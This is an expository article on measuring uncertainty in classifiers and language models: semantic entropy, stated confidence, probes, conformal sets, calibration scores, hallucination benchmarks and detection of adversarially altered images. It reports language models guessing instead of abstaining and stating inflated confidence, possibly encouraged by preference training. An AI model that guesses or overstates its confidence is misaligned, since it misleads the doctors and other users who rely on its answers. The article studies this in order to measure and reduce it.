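Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Sample M answers to the prompt from the same model, changing only the random seed.
2. Sort the answers into groups by meaning. Compare each new answer with the first answer in each existing group, and add it to a group if the two entail each other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. If it matches none of them, it starts a new group.
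3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. If the token probabilities aren't available, use the share of the M answers that fall in each group.
4. Take the entropy over the groups:

SE(x*) = −Σ_c P(c | x*) log₂ P(c | x*)

A language model also judges the entailment in step 2. Its input must include the question, because "KRAS G12C" on its own isn't a claim.

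Suppose the doctor's software samples ten answers. Seven say G12C in various wordings, two say G12D and one says G12V. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits

If all ten sentences were worded differently and the software treated each as a separate answer, the entropy would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.35 in this example.

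The entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is 1.16 bits whether the doctor sees "G12C" or "G12V". She learns more about the displayed answer from the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.7 for "G12C" and 0.1 for "G12V".

The result also depends on the sampling settings. A lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, just as it sharpens a classifier's softmax. If each of the three answers were a single token with these probabilities, halving the temperature would reduce the entropy from 1.16 to 0.51 bits. A threshold for "too uncertain" is therefore valid only for the settings it was chosen with. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) points out that existing detectors rely on such empirical thresholds. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate, because an answer with a 5% probability is missing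 from all ten about 60% of the time.

Ten sampled answers all come from one set of weights, so semantic entropy is closer to the softmax entropy of a single classifier than to disagreement between networks. Farquhar and colleagues don't try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If the doctor asks for one side effect of ibuprofen, the model might name a different one each time and be right every time. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a standard way to turn entropy into confidence, in which confidence is 1 at zero entropy and falls towards 0 as entropy grows. For the ibuprofen question, this would give low confidence to a correct answer. Several separately trained models would form a real ensemble, but they would require far more computation and might agree too much if Kirsch's results for wide networks carry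 over.

### How well it worked in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. They withheld the background passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few mistakes with them. The table shows the average AUROC for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

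| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Probe trained on correct and incorrect answers | 0.687 |

P(True) prompts the model with its main answer and its sampled answers, and the score is the probability the model assigns to the reply that the main answer is true. The version of semantic entropy based only on counts did about as well as the full version.

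They also applied the method to short biographies written by GPT-4. They extracted 150 factual claims about 21 people, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Each claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. This score identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only once the software rejected more than a fifth of the claims.

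These results come from older models and may not hold for current ones. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may have shrunk or disappeared since.

The grouping step can also fail. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The software put these compatible answers in separate groups and flagged a confabulation. Whether such a difference in detail matters depends on the context. A doctor would probably want "a low dose" and "5 mg" in separate groups.

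Later work has tried to reduce the computation or handle longer text. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that takes much less computation. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores one claim at a time. It samples 25 responses to the prompt, classifies each as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards the claim, and takes the entropy over these three categories. This avoids having to write questions, but a low score does not show whether the responses support or contradict the claim, because the entropy is zero whenever all 25 fall in the same category.

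### When a model repeats the same false answer

If the model answers "KRAS G12D" in all ten samples, there is only one group, so the semantic entropy is zero even if the answer is wrong. The score depends only on the model's own probabilities, so it can't distinguish a true answer from a false one that the model gives just as consistently. More samples would show more precisely how often the model answers "G12D", but not whether that answer is right.

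A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly when its training text contains a common misconception or when it makes the same reasoning error each time. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation and state that their method doesn't address them. In a press release from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar called confident and systematic failures the most dangerous kind. Low semantic entropy shows only that the answers agree, so *HalluScan* goes too far in interpreting it as a sign of factual grounding.

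It isn't clear how many errors are of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations were a main category of error in their tests, because semantic entropy did better than a probe that could in principle detect other errors too. This is weak evidence, because the probe was a simple classifier trained on at most a few hundred questions from each dataset and may have been a poor detector. If newer models make fewer arbitrary mistakes, repeated mistakes could make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

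*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) states that agreement among sampled answers is informative only when correct answers concentrate in one group and incorrect answers scatter. The paper describes training models so that the confidence derived from their sampled answers matches their accuracy more closely, and reports improvements in both calibration and AUROC. Training for agreement alone would be risky, because a model could achieve it by always giving the same wrong answer.

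Varying the prompt as well as the random seed might expose some repeated errors. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, paraphrasing made little difference to the estimates, but reordering the evidence in the prompt changed them materially. A doctor could therefore get a different level of confidence by listing the same symptoms in a different order.

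### Stated confidence

The doctor can also ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model and takes only a few more words of output, but the reply is generated text like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they express it.

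Recent tests support some of this scepticism. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that, when answering scientific questions, models stated only a few different scores, most of them high. For instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, the calibration plots showed no correlation between the stated score and accuracy. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did slightly better, most clearly OpenAI's gpt-oss family on two difficult sets of science questions, GPQA and SciBench.

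*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* found that stated confidence also varied among sampled answers with the same meaning. Two answers of "G12C" might come with confidences of 90% and 60%, and the doctor would usually see only one. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* found that probabilities measured over meanings were more accurate and had lower losses than stated confidences on the same professional texts.

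*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone doesn't consistently remove overconfidence, but that combining stated confidence with sampling can help. For example, the software could request a confidence score with each of the ten answers and average the scores within each group.

Preference training may be part of the cause. In this stage, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If the judges can't easily check the facts and favour answers that sound sure, training raises the stated confidence without making the answers more accurate. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* attributes the pile-up of high scores to bias in the training data, but comparing finished models can't separate the effect of preference training from that of other stages.

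The effect also depends on what the judges reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* lists listener-aware preference tuning among the methods that can improve confidence estimates. A developer could also penalise the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with a correct answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model is right 70% of the time on some type of question, always stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.30, while always stating 70% gives 0.21, the lowest possible.

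*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model's internals before and after training it to state calibrated confidence. The training moved wrong answers from the high-confidence group to the low-confidence group, rather than lowering confidence on all answers. It mainly changed how the later layers turned internal activations into a stated score. This suggests that the model already held useful information about its errors before this training but didn't express it well.

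### Probes on internal activations

A probe tries to read that information directly. It is a small model, often a linear one, that takes the language model's activations as input. A probe for correctness might compute

P(correct) = σ(v · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at the last token, σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and v and b are coefficients fitted to questions with known answers. Once the probe has been fitted, using it requires almost no computation and no further samples.

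Unlike semantic entropy, a correctness probe can in principle detect repeated errors, because its training labels come from outside the language model. If the training questions include many misconceptions that the model repeats, the probe may learn to recognize the activations that accompany them. But it may also learn features specific to those questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that the probe performed worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. A hospital would therefore have little reason to trust a probe trained on trivia questions to assess answers about drug interactions.

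*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains linear probes on a model's activations to predict the semantic entropy that repeated sampling would have given. The paper reports that activations capture this entropy across a range of models, tasks, layers and token positions. The probes don't need labeled correct answers, since the training targets come from the model's own samples. But a false answer that the model always repeats has a semantic entropy of zero, so a perfect probe would give it the lowest possible uncertainty.

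Either kind of probe needs access to the activations, which a hospital doesn't have if it uses a model only through a company's website.

### Flawed correctness labels

To measure how well any of these signals works, researchers need to know which answers are right. They can check an image classifier by comparing its predicted class with the correct label, but for text, a person or a program has to decide whether an answer means the same as a reference answer, which may be wrong or too narrow. Farquhar and colleagues graded answers automatically and checked the grades against human judgements, but they note that fixed reference answers don't capture the flexibility of a real conversation.

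Grading errors distort the measured AUROC of an uncertainty score more when the model is more accurate. Suppose a score ranks every wrong answer above every right one, so its true AUROC is 1, but the grader marks a random 5% of the right answers as wrong. If the model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, the grader adds 25 false errors to the 500 real ones, and the measured AUROC is 0.98. If the model answers 900 correctly, there are 45 false errors and 100 real ones, and the measured AUROC is 0.84. A benchmark with accurate enough grading for the models of 2023 could therefore make a good uncertainty score look mediocre when used with a current model.

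Systematic grading errors can favour a particular method. If a grader tends to mark long answers as wrong, a method that assigns higher uncertainty to long answers, such as the uncorrected token probability, will look better than it is.

Some benchmark developers correct their questions over time. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 1.1 of its factual benchmark, AA-Omniscience. The company revised ambiguous or incorrect questions, removed questions that had become too easy or were in the public set, and added new ones.

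### Conformal methods for text

According to Gillis and Trappenberg, none of the common heuristic signals for text has a guarantee that still holds when the model, prompt or domain changes. Conformal prediction can provide a guarantee within one domain, but it can't test every possible answer against a cut-off, because there are infinitely many. Methods for text therefore build a set from sampled answers, with the aim that it contains at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability.

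In a simple version, the hospital could sample ten answers to each of 99 calibration questions, group them by meaning and rank the groups from largest to smallest. Each question's score is the rank of the first group that a grader accepts. If the 90th smallest score is 2, the software returns the two largest groups for each new question, and at least one of them is acceptable for 90% or more of questions like those in the calibration data.

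If the model never produces an acceptable answer to a question, that question's score is infinite. If this happens for ten or more of the 99 questions, the cut-off is also infinite, and even all ten sampled answers aren't enough for the guarantee. The software would then have to abstain or use a lower target. Repeated false answers affect conformal prediction because the grader rejects them in the calibration data. But the guarantee holds only on average over questions, and only for what the grader accepts as correct. If the grader makes the same mistake as the model, the set can satisfy the guarantee and still mislead the doctor.

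Results so far are promising in restricted settings. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, sets with a 90% target covered 94% and 90% of held-out cases. Gillis and Trappenberg consider conformal generation the clearest step towards a principled measure, but note that it is still limited to narrow kinds of output. They also describe a variant that calibrates on the nearest examples, intended for prompts that differ from the calibration data.

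### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model that can't answer a question can say so, but many current models guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test both factual knowledge and the recognition of gaps in it. Its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

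The denominator contains every question the model didn't answer correctly, so the rate measures how often it gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

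| Model | Effort | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October 2026 | 4% |

The rate can change quickly between models from the same company. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra in September. The rate can also change with the settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort.

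How a test is scored affects whether guessing raises a model's average score. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average. The benchmark's net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so the same guess loses 0.4 points on average, and guessing helps only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Developers who train or select models with the simpler scoring may therefore encourage guessing.

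A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, which is far smaller than the models in the table, has one of the lowest rates at 8%. A model can also have a high rate even if most of its answers are correct. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, which means that out of every 1,000 questions, it answered about 790 correctly and 120 wrongly, and the other 90 were partially correct or not attempted. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 120/210, or 57%. Among its answers that were either fully correct or wrong, only about 13% were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

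None of these percentages is the uncertainty of the answer about sotorasib. A hallucination rate of 59% doesn't mean that this answer has a 59% chance of being false. The rate is an average over thousands of questions, so it is the same for a question the model always gets right and one it answers at random. It also applies only to questions the model failed to answer correctly, so the doctor would have to know that the answer wasn't correct before she could use the rate.

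## Checking whether the reported uncertainty is right

Suppose the hospital's classifier gives a lesion an 80% chance of being benign, and a biopsy then shows it is malignant. The 80% may still have been right, because one in five such lesions should be malignant. A single outcome can refute only a stated probability of 0% or 100%. A benign result wouldn't have confirmed the 80% either, since it would also be likely if the true chance were 60% or 95%.

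Outcomes from other patients are of limited help in checking the uncertainty reported for one patient. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) compares two large groups in which 60% of the members go on to reoffend. In one group, everybody has a 60% risk. In the other, 60% are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. For two members picked at random from either group, the chance is 0.36 that both reoffend, 0.48 that exactly one does, and 0.16 that neither does, so the outcomes alone can't show which group is which.

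With more information, members of the same group might be assigned different risks. *On Individual Risk* (2014) therefore treats a person's risk as relative to the information used to estimate it. A lesion might have an 80% chance of being benign given the photograph and a 99% chance given the photograph and a blood test, and both figures could be correct.

### Scores over a whole test set

Since nobody can check the 80% for one patient, researchers check stated probabilities over many. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

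ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the lesion classifier is 99% confident about 800 of 1,000 photographs and gets 776 of them right, which is 97%. It is 60% confident about the other 200 and gets 144 right, which is 72%. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 0.04.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all 1,000 photographs went into one bin, the average confidence would be 91.2% and the accuracy 92%, so the ECE would be only 0.008. The overconfidence on the easy photographs would nearly cancel the underconfidence on the hard ones. Very narrow bins inflate the ECE, because each contains so few photographs that chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy.

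A forecaster that always states 92% has an ECE of zero but can't help the hospital choose which photographs to send to a specialist. Other scores reveal the difference:

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 92% | 0 | 0.074 | 0.279 | 0.50 |
| 99% or 60% | 0.04 | 0.067 | 0.243 | 0.77 |

Lower is better for all of these except AUROC. The Brier score and the log loss are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If the network states a confidence of q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

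p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Suppose a network reports probability q that its answer is right, and the true probability is p. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average squared difference between q and the outcome is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The network can't change the first term by changing q, and the second is zero only if q = p. The log loss is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, and its average is also lowest at q = p.

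The two rules differ most for rare events. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a certain cancer and the classifier always gives that cancer a probability of zero, its average Brier score is only 0.000001 worse than if it always gave 0.001, but its log loss is infinite. A dangerous mistake about a rare disease can therefore barely change the Brier score, while a single extreme prediction can dominate the log loss.

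The Brier score also shows why the forecaster with the worse calibration did better in the table. That forecaster's score is 0.0736 − 0.0100 + 0.0032 = 0.0668. The first term is the variance of the outcomes, which is the same for both forecasters. The second is subtracted because the forecaster separates easy photographs from hard ones, and the third is added because its calibration is poor. The constant forecaster's second and third terms are both zero, so its score is 0.0736.

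If the model may abstain, a risk–coverage curve is more informative. It plots the error rate among the inputs the model answers against the share it answers, with the least uncertain inputs answered first. (Papers call this share "coverage", but it is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set.) The constant forecaster has an error rate of 8% at every point. The other forecaster has an error rate of 3% when it answers up to 80% of the photographs, and the rate climbs to 8% as it answers the rest.

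The area under this curve is 0.08 for the constant forecaster and 0.035 for the other. A more accurate network can have a smaller area even if its uncertainty ranks inputs no better. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales the area so that the best possible ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

### Groups and repeated labels

Like average accuracy and marginal coverage, calibration over a whole test set can hide poor results for one group of patients. Multi-calibration therefore requires the stated probabilities to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) connects multi-calibration to a test in which a medical board receives patients' files with the predicted probabilities. The outcomes in the files are either real or drawn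 at random using those probabilities, and the probabilities pass if the board can't tell which. The paper proves that multi-calibration for a suitable list of groups is essentially equivalent to passing this test when the board is limited to a corresponding set of checks.

The test is harder to pass if the board can also run the classifier on patients of its choice. Dwork and colleagues argue that this is a reason to give auditors such access as well as a record of past predictions. But the list of groups can't cover every individual, because a patient with a unique combination of features would be a group of one, and her single outcome isn't enough to check whether the reported uncertainty is right.

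Collecting several labels for the same input comes closer to checking the uncertainty at x* itself. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 35 of 50 people label an image "cat", a researcher can compare the network's probability for "cat" with 70%. Even with 50 labels, that 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The 70% also measures how people label the image, which may differ from the truth, just as fifty doctors could all call a lesion benign and be wrong.

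A test set with several labels for each input, unlike an ordinary one, allows a direct check of conditional coverage, which is coverage at a single input. *probly* reports this check for four conformal methods with a 90% target on MiceBone, an image set of this kind. Marginal coverage, the average over all images, was about 90% for all four methods. But only 74% to 79% of the images, depending on the method, had prediction sets containing at least 90% of the labels people had given them.

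### Epistemic uncertainty has no observable true value

Repeated labels can show how ambiguous an image is, but not how much epistemic uncertainty a model should report for it. Two developers with the same data and different reasonable priors could report different amounts at x*, and no measurement of the lesion would show which was right.

The excess risk at x* is a more concrete target, but it depends on the true probabilities, which can't be determined from a single label. Researchers therefore usually judge epistemic estimates indirectly, by how well they work in tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing examples to label, as *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) explains.

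Paplhám and colleagues show that these tasks call for different scores. The best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the density of unfamiliar inputs at x* divided by the density of familiar ones. This ratio doesn't depend on how good the network's prediction is. The best score for choosing an example to label is the expected improvement across all inputs after retraining with that example. An input with high excess risk may be so unusual that labelling it would barely improve predictions for other inputs.

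The study then used repeated labels to estimate the excess risk and compared 14 methods. On CIFAR-10H, the methods' ranking at identifying excess risk correlated only weakly with their ranking in active learning (0.18) and in detecting unfamiliar images (0.18 for images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones). Chance variation between training runs doesn't explain these low correlations, since the excess-risk rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.93.

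The ranking by selective prediction, in which the model abstains on the most uncertain inputs, was much closer, with a correlation of 0.96. This was largely because most of the networks' risk on CIFAR-10H was excess risk, so the best images to abstain on were nearly the same for both tasks. On a set of tree photographs where more of the risk came from ambiguity, the correlation fell to 0.25. The study used only one network design per dataset, but its results are a good reason to distrust claims that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well in general.

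### Simulated data and joint predictions

If researchers generate the data themselves, they know the true probabilities. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) uses randomly generated neural networks to produce the data and tests joint predictions, which give probabilities for the labels of several inputs together.

The coin and the Swahili word "kichwa" show why joint predictions matter. Someone who knows no Swahili gives "head" a probability of 0.5 in both cases. If she is asked to predict two tosses of the coin, she should give two heads a probability of 0.25. But if she is asked twice what the word means, she should give "head" both times a probability of 0.5, because the meaning doesn't change between questions. If the word means "head", this joint prediction has a log loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for someone who treats the two answers as independent. On a single question, both people would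 have a log loss of 0.69.

For the hospital, the equivalent is two patients with the same rare kind of lesion. If the network is uncertain because it hasn't learned to classify that kind, giving it the biopsy result for one lesion should change its prediction for the other.

Several of the most popular Bayesian methods did poorly at joint prediction in the Neural Testbed. The quality of joint predictions was closely related to performance in a bandit problem, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the rewards. The quality of single-input predictions was not significantly related to bandit performance. In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), which uses the same testbed, all the methods did about equally well on single inputs after tuning but differed on joint predictions. The testbed's problems are small and artificial, and *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized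 Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes it as a sanity check. Failing it shows that a method has a problem, but passing doesn't show that the method will work on photographs of skin.

### The 2019 study of shifted data

Until 2019, most comparisons used test data from the same source as the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, set the standard for testing uncertainty estimates on data that differ from the training data. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs, giving 80 altered versions of each test set with the correct labels still known. They also tested models that classify text, predict clicks on advertisements, and classify bacterial DNA.

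The table shows the ECE across the altered test sets. A quarter of the altered sets had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
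| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | no result | no result |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the corruption got stronger, and good calibration on the original photographs usually didn't carry over. Temperature scaling helped with mild corruption, but much less with severe corruption. The ensemble held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve its calibration under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage wasn't simply a matter of size. (A network with twice the filters still takes less computation than ten ordinary ones.)

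The methods ranked less consistently on data other than photographs. On handwritten digits, variational inference did best under strong shifts. On the advertising data, the median ECE was 0.085 for dropout, 0.097 for the ordinary network and 0.100 for the ensemble, although the ensemble had the best Brier score. Even the best method could be badly overconfident. When the researchers mixed familiar bacteria with unfamiliar ones, fewer than 65% of the answers the ensemble gave with at least 90% confidence were correct.

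### Does the ranking hold?

For image classification, later work mostly supports the case for ensembles. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on data with changes that occur in practice, such as a different mammography scanner or tissue stain. Ensembles of three were better calibrated than their members, on data like the training data and on the changed data. Starting from a large pre-trained network also improved calibration.

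Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data, about one for every ten ordinary examples, helped a single network but often made calibration worse for ensembles. Better calibration on changed data also often came with worse calibration on the original data, so a hospital can't assume that one setting will be best for both.

An ensemble does not always fix poor calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images under simulated cloud. For one pre-trained model under heavy cloud, temperature scaling fitted to clear images did not reduce the expected calibration error (ECE), which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped, but large errors remained.

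The best method also depends on the task. In the ImageNet benchmark in *probly*, a single ordinary network was highly competitive at abstaining on likely errors. Deep ensembles clearly beat it at detecting very unfamiliar images, and evidential networks did poorly at both tasks. A hospital that only wants to catch mistakes on ordinary photographs may therefore gain little from an ensemble.

With small training sets, the ranking of two methods can reverse as the number of examples changes, even on one task. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained six methods on 50 random samples of each training-set size and estimated the probability that one method was truly better than another. On simulated data, the probability that dropout beat a deep ensemble was 1.4% with 30 training examples and about 100% with 50. On building energy-efficiency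 data, it was about 100% with 50 examples and 1.9% with 200. On concrete data, it was 45% with 200 examples, which is inconclusive. A benchmark that trains each method on one small sample could therefore rank the two methods either way.

If the test data differ enough from the training data, the reported uncertainty may be wrong whichever method is used. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets with a target of 95% coverage. On data similar to the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. They then tested the methods on conditions largely or entirely missing from the training data, such as concrete older than any in the training set or an engine with a new kind of fault. Average coverage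 fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval.

Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference between the methods' ranks in these conditions (p = 0.63), but with only seven datasets, the test could have missed a real difference. Improvements from tuning on familiar data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements in the new conditions, so such tuning did not solve the problem.

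The twelfth method, a weighted form of conformal prediction, returned an infinite interval for 85% of the inputs on average. On the concrete data, its finite intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

Gillis and Trappenberg's high rating of deep ensembles is based partly on the 2019 study. The rating seems fair for image classification when enough compute is available. The newer results don't support a general ranking for other kinds of data, and none of these benchmarks shows which method is best at a particular x*.

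### When to abstain

The hospital still has to decide which predictions to act on. Let u be the probability that the network's answer is wrong, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a referral to a specialist. Acting on the answer costs uE on average, and a referral costs R. The hospital should therefore refer the patient if

u > R / E

If an error costs €5,000 and a referral €200, the uncertainty threshold is 0.04, so the hospital should refer every patient whose answer has less than 96% confidence. Acting on an answer with an uncertainty of 0.10 would cost €500 on average. If the specialist is wrong 1% of the time, a referral costs another €50 on average and the threshold rises to 0.05. Paplhám and colleagues trace this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work.

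Missing a cancer is usually much worse than a false alarm, so the threshold should depend on the answer. Suppose a missed cancer costs €20,000, a false alarm €1,000 and a referral still €200, and the chance of malignancy is p. Answering "benign" costs €20,000p on average, which is less than a referral if p is below 0.01. Answering "malignant" costs €1,000(1 − p), which is less than a referral if p is above 0.80. The hospital should refer patients when p is between 0.01 and 0.80. A lesion with a 95% chance of being benign would go to the specialist, but one with an 85% chance of being malignant would not.

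These rules work only if the stated probabilities are right. Suppose the hospital sets the 0.04 threshold using its own photographs, where answers with a stated uncertainty of 0.02 are wrong 2% of the time. It then opens a clinic with a different camera, where 10% of such answers are wrong. Acting on one now costs €500 on average instead of €100, which is more than the €200 cost of a referral, but the software still accepts these answers because 0.02 is below the threshold. If the new camera instead raises all the uncertainties, the software may refer most patients and leave the specialists with more cases than they can see.

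A hospital with a fixed number of specialist appointments could instead refer the most uncertain 20% of patients at each clinic. This requires only a good ranking, which can stay good even when calibration gets much worse. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) reports an example from models of molecules. When the test set was changed to higher-energy arrangements of atoms, the uncertainties ranked the errors better than before, but the calibration error grew about fourfold for one way of training and sevenfold for another. However, a fixed share doesn't adjust to the number of errors, so if the new camera makes half the answers wrong, referring 20% of patients leaves many errors among the rest.

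The hospital can find out whether the stated uncertainty is still right at the new clinic by checking a random sample of the accepted answers there. Among 200 answers with a stated uncertainty of 0.02, it should expect about four errors if the figure is still right, and about 20 if the true error rate is 10%. If it confirms diagnoses only for referred patients, it will never see the errors among the accepted answers.

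## Inputs altered to mislead the uncertainty estimate

A rare lesion or a new camera can mislead a classifier by accident, but someone can also mislead it on purpose by altering the input. For example, a clinic that earns money from operations could change the pixels in a photograph of a benign lesion too slightly for a doctor to notice, but enough to make the hospital's classifier predict "malignant". Researchers have proposed using uncertainty estimates to detect such adversarial examples.

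### Why uncertainty might reveal an altered image

Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. One explanation of adversarial examples is that they lie just outside this part, where the training data don't determine a network's output. If so, ensemble members that agree on real photographs could disagree on altered ones, and their disagreement would reveal the alteration.

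*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) argued that mutual information should be a better detector than total entropy if this explanation is right. A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high entropy, so a detector based on entropy would flag it even though nobody has altered it. Its mutual information is low if the members agree that it is ambiguous. Alterations that make a network favour the wrong class also tend to lower the entropy, which makes the altered image look safer than the original.

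Mutual information only partly avoids this second problem, because it can never exceed the total entropy. If the averaged prediction gives one of two classes a probability of 99%, the total entropy is 0.08 bits, so the mutual information can't be higher than that. A sufficiently confident prediction therefore always has low mutual information, even if it is wrong.

### Digits, cats and dogs

Smith and Gal first compared entropy and mutual information on images halfway between two handwritten digits. They made some by blending the pixels, which gives two superimposed digits that look unlike any real one. They made others with an autoencoder, which gives a plausible digit with an intermediate shape. Entropy was high for both kinds wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant for the plausible digits but peaked for the superimposed ones, as the argument predicted.

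Smith and Gal used an autoencoder that describes each image with only two numbers to draw a map of images, which they shaded by the uncertainty of a network with Monte Carlo dropout. The uncertainty, measured by mutual information, was low near the real digits. It should have been high everywhere else, but the map had "holes" where the network was confident about meaningless images, one of which it classified as a 2. Smith and Gal suggest that this is because dropout describes only one mode of the posterior. Combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, into an ensemble removed some of the holes, but they showed this only on the map and gave no numbers.

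The larger test used photographs of cats and dogs. Smith and Gal retrained the last part of a ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet, with dropout and ran each image through it 20 times. The detector had to distinguish altered photographs from ordinary and noisy ones. The table shows the AUROC for three standard ways of altering images, with each pixel value changing by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

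| Alteration | Entropy, without dropout | Entropy, with dropout | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Fast gradient | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Momentum iterative | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Entropy was worse than guessing in every row, which means the network was usually more certain about the altered photographs than about the others. Only mutual information was useful, and only slightly for the fast gradient method. Allowing changes of up to 10 gave similar results.

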